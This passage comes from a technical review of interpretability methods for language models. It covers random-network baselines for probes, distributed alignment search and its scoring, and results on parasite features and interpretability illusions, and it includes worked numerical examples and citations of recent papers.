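The smallest possible p-value is 0.048 with 20 random copies and 0.0099 with 100, the number the paper used. On sentiment, every layer of trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random copies. On parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies.

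A third experiment used Pythia-160M's representations of place names to predict the places' coordinates. The random copies kept the trained word embeddings, which alone explained about 45 per cent of the variance in the coordinates. The random layers reduced this to 38 per cent by the final layer, while the trained layers raised it slightly. Because the copies share the trained embeddings, the comparison tests whether the later layers add anything. Randomising every weight would test whether training mattered at all.

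At a 5 per cent threshold, up to one random network in 20 will still pass a comparison with fully random networks, so the paper slightly overstates the result when it says that no false discoveries of this kind can remain after the comparison. A trained network that fails to beat the random copies may also still have the feature.

### Distributed alignment search

A probe only reads activations, so it can pick up information that the network never uses. Distributed alignment search, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests for use by intervening. The researcher starts with an algorithm that contains some intermediate variable, and chooses a layer of the network and a number of dimensions, k, in which to look for it. The search then works on pairs of inputs, a base and a source:

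1. Run the network on both inputs and record the hidden states h_b and h_s at the chosen layer.
2. Multiply both by an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates or reflects the space without stretching it.
3. Replace the first k coordinates of the rotated base state with those of the source.
4. Rotate the result back and run the remaining layers.

As in the interchange training behind InterpBench, the researcher makes the matching swap in the algorithm and trains for agreement between the two outputs. Here, though, training adjusts only R, and the network's own weights stay fixed. If k is 1 and v is the first row of R, the new hidden state is

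h_new = h_b + (v·h_s − v·h_b)v.

The score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of held-out base-source input pairs on which the network gives the algorithm's answer after the swap. In one standard task, the network receives four items and must output true if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. If both pairs match in the base and the first pair differs in the source, replacing the base's value of the first-pair variable with the source's should change the answer from true to false.

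An intermediate score can mean that the algorithm is right for only some inputs. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, trained GPT-2 small to compute "(A and B) or C" and searched for a direction that carried the final answer. One early location scored 0.78, but it worked mainly on inputs where "A and B" was false, which makes the answer equal to C. If A, B and C are independent and each is true half the time, a direction that carries only C would score 0.81.

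### Matching any network to any algorithm

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires R to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, replaced it with an arbitrary invertible function and proved that any algorithm then passes every interchange test on any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
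- Every layer gives different inputs different hidden states.
- In every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network already solves the task.

The second condition holds almost surely for untrained transformers if activations are exact real numbers. The third condition can fail in theory when the vocabulary is very large, though language models seem able to produce all their outputs in practice.

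Roughly, the theorem holds because a hidden state that is unique to an input can serve as a label for it. An unrestricted map can then work like a lookup table, sending each swapped combination of labels to a hidden state that produces the algorithm's answer. Sutter, Minder and colleagues compare this to extreme overfitting.

The last condition excludes untrained networks, so the evidence about them comes from experiments. On the matching task, with orthogonal maps, accuracy for the two intermediate variables fell substantially in the third layer of a trained three-layer network, as expected. This drop would normally suggest that the network had finished using the variables. With a flexible invertible neural network as the map, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the network used them. An untrained network scored over 80 per cent with the most flexible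 map.

The second set of experiments used the indirect object task and Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one variable, which recorded the order of the names. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, but flexible maps scored 100 per cent on untrained models of every size. In the largest model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. The scores of orthogonal maps rose roughly as the model's own performance improved, and came close to perfect only at the end of training.

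In the untrained models, the map must be doing most of the computation. The network's hidden states differ from one input to another, and its outputs respond to those states. The map learns how to connect the states to the outputs.

Training has limits that the theorem does not cover. One algorithm for the matching task, which copies the first item and computes the answer in a single step, scored near 50 per cent with every map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps. On the indirect object task, a map trained on some names also failed on prompts with other names. Testing maps on unseen names is therefore a useful check, if maps for networks that do contain the variable can pass it.

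Restricting the map to rotations does not reliably solve the problem, even though a rotation can compute very little by itself. Orthogonal maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, and a small example shows how a rotation can find a variable that the network does not use.

### One added neuron

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a language model that correctly chooses between "is" and "are". In one layer, a single coordinate controls the choice, with negative values giving "is" and positive values "are". They copy the model and add one neuron to that layer. The neuron records the gender of the sentence's subject and has no outgoing weights, so the copy gives the same output as the original on every input.

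The false hypothesis is that gender controls the verb, with "is" after a masculine subject and "are" after a feminine one. In this example, the added neuron is −3 for "The man next to the counter" and 3 for "The woman next to the counter". Both subjects are singular, so the number coordinate is −1 for both. The states, written as (gender, number), are (−3, −1) and (3, −1).

The next swap is along v = (1, 1)/√2, the direction halfway between the two axes. The man's state has a projection of −4/√2 onto v and the woman's has 2/√2, a difference of 6/√2. The swap therefore adds (6/√2)v = (3, 3) to the man's state, which gives (0, 2). The number coordinate is now positive, so the verb changes to "are".

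The change came from a neuron that affects nothing. The rotation measured a difference in gender and wrote half of it into the number coordinate. But one flipped verb is not a full pass of the interchange test, which also covers the other kinds of pair:

| Base | Source | State after the swap | Network's verb | Verb under the false rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | man | (−3, −1) | is | is |
| man | woman | (0, 2) | are | are |
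| woman | man | (0, −4) | is | is |
| woman | woman | (3, −1) | is | are |

The direction therefore scores 75 per cent if all four kinds are equally common. No other map could fix the last row, because swapping a sentence with itself leaves the hidden state unchanged.

A rotation can transfer at most half of the difference in gender to the number coordinate, reaching that maximum at 45 degrees. Sutter, Yao and colleagues set the neuron to −1 or 1, so this swap would move the number coordinate only to zero. By contrast, an invertible linear map can take the difference along one direction and add it along another with any multiplier, so even a weak gender signal can flip the verb.

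### Parasite features in real models

In general, an alignment map has found a parasite feature if it uses a discriminative direction to move hidden states along a steering direction, although the two directions are causally independent in the model. A discriminative direction separates the hidden states of two classes of input, as the gender neuron does, and a steering direction controls the output, as the number coordinate does.

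Sutter, Yao and colleagues do not fully formalize "causally independent". They suggest that two directions should usually qualify if they concern unrelated concepts in the training data, or if moving along one does not affect the decision boundary of the other.

They also prove that an invertible linear map can link any such pair of directions if the classes are far enough apart. The multiplier must be large enough to flip the output when the classes differ, but small enough that variation within a class doesn't flip it. For rotations, the separation between the classes must also exceed the range of values along the steering direction.

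By the theorem, the map then passes for every pair of inputs. This also requires that the network's ordinary answers already match the algorithm's, as the last row of the table shows. That condition nearly holds for two-digit addition, where the model tested gets 99.1 per cent of sums right, but it does not hold for the gender rule.

The experiments use a rotation followed by a linear map on two of the rotated coordinates. For the gender rule, the score is the factor by which the intervention multiplies the odds of the intended verb relative to the other one. At the best layer of GPT-2 Medium, this factor was typically about 13 with the rotation alone and 12 with the linear map added. In Qwen2-1.5B, it was 8 and 17. For comparison, real subject-verb agreement gave a factor of about 74 in Pythia-1B. A 17-fold increase does not flip the verb if the model originally favoured "is" by 50 to 1,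 so these scores show strong influence but don't measure how often the rule succeeded.

A similar experiment on Llama 3.1 8B used sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding". Swapping a direction that separated entertainment from food changed the odds of the model calling the sentence positive rather than negative by a factor of about 37, even though the nouns and adjectives were not in the training data.

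Neither rule is a serious hypothesis. Addition is more worrying, because the carried 1 is a plausible variable and *MIB* includes it. The ones digits produce a carry in 27 + 64 = 91 but not in 18 + 11 = 29, so replacing the first sum's carry with the second's should change 91 to 81. Plain rotations failed to isolate this variable in Llama 3.1 8B, but the extended map produced the right answers at layer 20.

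Sutter, Yao and colleagues then trained the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by each amount from 1 to 9 instead of 10, and it reached at least 96.6 per cent accuracy every time. With an amount of 3, for example, the swap would turn 91 into 88. No sensible method of addition does this, so a high score for an amount of 10 is little evidence that the model uses a carry variable at that location. The variable could still be real, since a map this flexible would probably succeed in that case too.

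### Ways to check an alignment

The false amounts provide a null test for the map, much as random weights do for a probe. The network, layer and training procedure stay the same, and only the hypothesis changes, to one that nobody believes. If the plausible hypothesis scores no better than the implausible ones, its score is not evidence for it.

Another check is to remove the directions the map found. Removing these two dimensions lowered Llama's accuracy on addition from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The difference is small in practice, though it is about 2.5 standard deviations. Sutter, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that this does not fully establish that the model ignores the two dimensions, because a backup mechanism could compensate for their loss.

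They also map the two dimensions by moving prompts to points across the plane and recording how the output changes. For genuine number agreement, the singular and plural prompts already lie in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. For the two suspected parasites, both classes of prompt lie in an area where the output does not change, and the line separating the classes is perpendicular to the line separating the outputs. In the small example, the man and the woman are also both on the "is" side.

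A probe can check what the subspace represents. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* (2026) used distributed alignment search on three language models that judged whether sums were correct, and found a subspace that could steer wrong judgements towards right ones. On new examples, a probe of this subspace predicted the model's judgement perfectly but the true answer only at chance. The model's judgements on those examples must also have been close to chance, because otherwise a probe could have beaten chance on the true answer by predicting the judgement. The subspace affected the output but did not represent whether the sum was correct.

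### The dispute over null spaces

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) had earlier described a similar illusion, built from two directions at right angles. The value along the disconnected direction differs between the two prompts, but the direction lies in the null space of the later layers, so changes along it don't affect them. Changes along the dormant direction can affect the output, but its value is the same on both prompts. Patching along the sum of the two directions adds half of the difference along the disconnected direction to the dormant one, as in the example with gender and number.

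Makelov and colleagues also give an equivalent description, in which the sum and difference of the original two directions both vary with the input and affect the output with opposite signs. Their effects normally cancel, but patching only one of them stops the cancellation. Makelov and colleagues argue that such pairs should exist in nearly every MLP between two communicating components, because an MLP's hidden layer has many more dimensions than its output and therefore a large null space. They consider it implausible that all these MLPs really represent the feature.

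"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" reports an apparent case of an illusory direction in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. A direction in one MLP seemed to carry the order of the names, although earlier work had found that this MLP contributes almost nothing to the task. To check a direction, the paper removes its null-space part and patches with what remains. It treats the direction as illusory if most of the effect disappears. A direction in the residual stream passed further checks, and the paper recommends looking there instead.

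Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that a genuine representation can have a null-space part too. The earlier layers determine which hidden states occur, and those states can have components in directions that later layers ignore. Discarding the null-space part may therefore damage a correct explanation.

Their example is Makelov and colleagues' own toy network, which copies its input x. Its three hidden units have the values x, 0 and x, and the output is twice the second plus the third. The third unit clearly carries the signal. But if the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, patching along the third unit's direction gives an output of 5, while patching with only the part of that direction outside the output weights' null space gives 1.8. A test that treats this drop as evidence of an illusion would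 therefore reject the correct direction.

The example is less decisive than it looks. Wu and colleagues note that Makelov and colleagues' code rescales the remaining part to length one, and they say that this would make the apparent illusion larger. Applying the patching formula directly gives the opposite result:

| Direction patched | Whole direction | Part outside null space | Same part, rescaled |
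|---|---|---|---|
| Third unit (genuine) | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| First and second units (illusory) | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

With rescaling, both the genuine and the illusory directions pass the check. The network has a single output, so only one direction lies outside the null space, and every rescaled patch uses it. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps more of its effect than the genuine one. Neither version of the check can distinguish the two directions here, which supports Wu and colleagues' broader point that a null-space component is not enough to identify an illusion.

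They also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. The directions in MLPs had an interchange accuracy of at most 4.2 per cent, compared with about 70 per cent in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues had measured how much a patch reduced the gap between the scores of the two names. That measure can reach 50 per cent when the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, which leaves the model's answer unchanged. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues had trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so training could have produced a direction that simply returns the source's answer.

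Parasite features avoid part of this dispute, because both directions can be useful to the model. A real language model uses gender to choose between "he" and "she", and number to choose between "is" and "are". The alignment map adds a link between gender and number that the model lacks. Sutter, Yao and colleagues regard Makelov and colleagues' illusions as a special case. Wu and colleagues' defence of null-space components does not justify the gender rule, since a competent model of English does not need gender to choose between "is" and "are".

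Researchers want to know whether the two directions are unrelated for the carry variable, and knowledge of English cannot settle this. A synthetic network could at least show which checks work. Its builder could give the added gender neuron an outgoing weight w, so that later layers read number plus w times gender. At w = 0 the link is absent, and above w = 1/3 the model actually produces "are" after "the woman". The 45-degree swap from the woman to the man produces "are" at all these settings, but changing the gender neuron alone from −3 to 3 shifts what the later layers read by 6w, which is zero when the link is absent.
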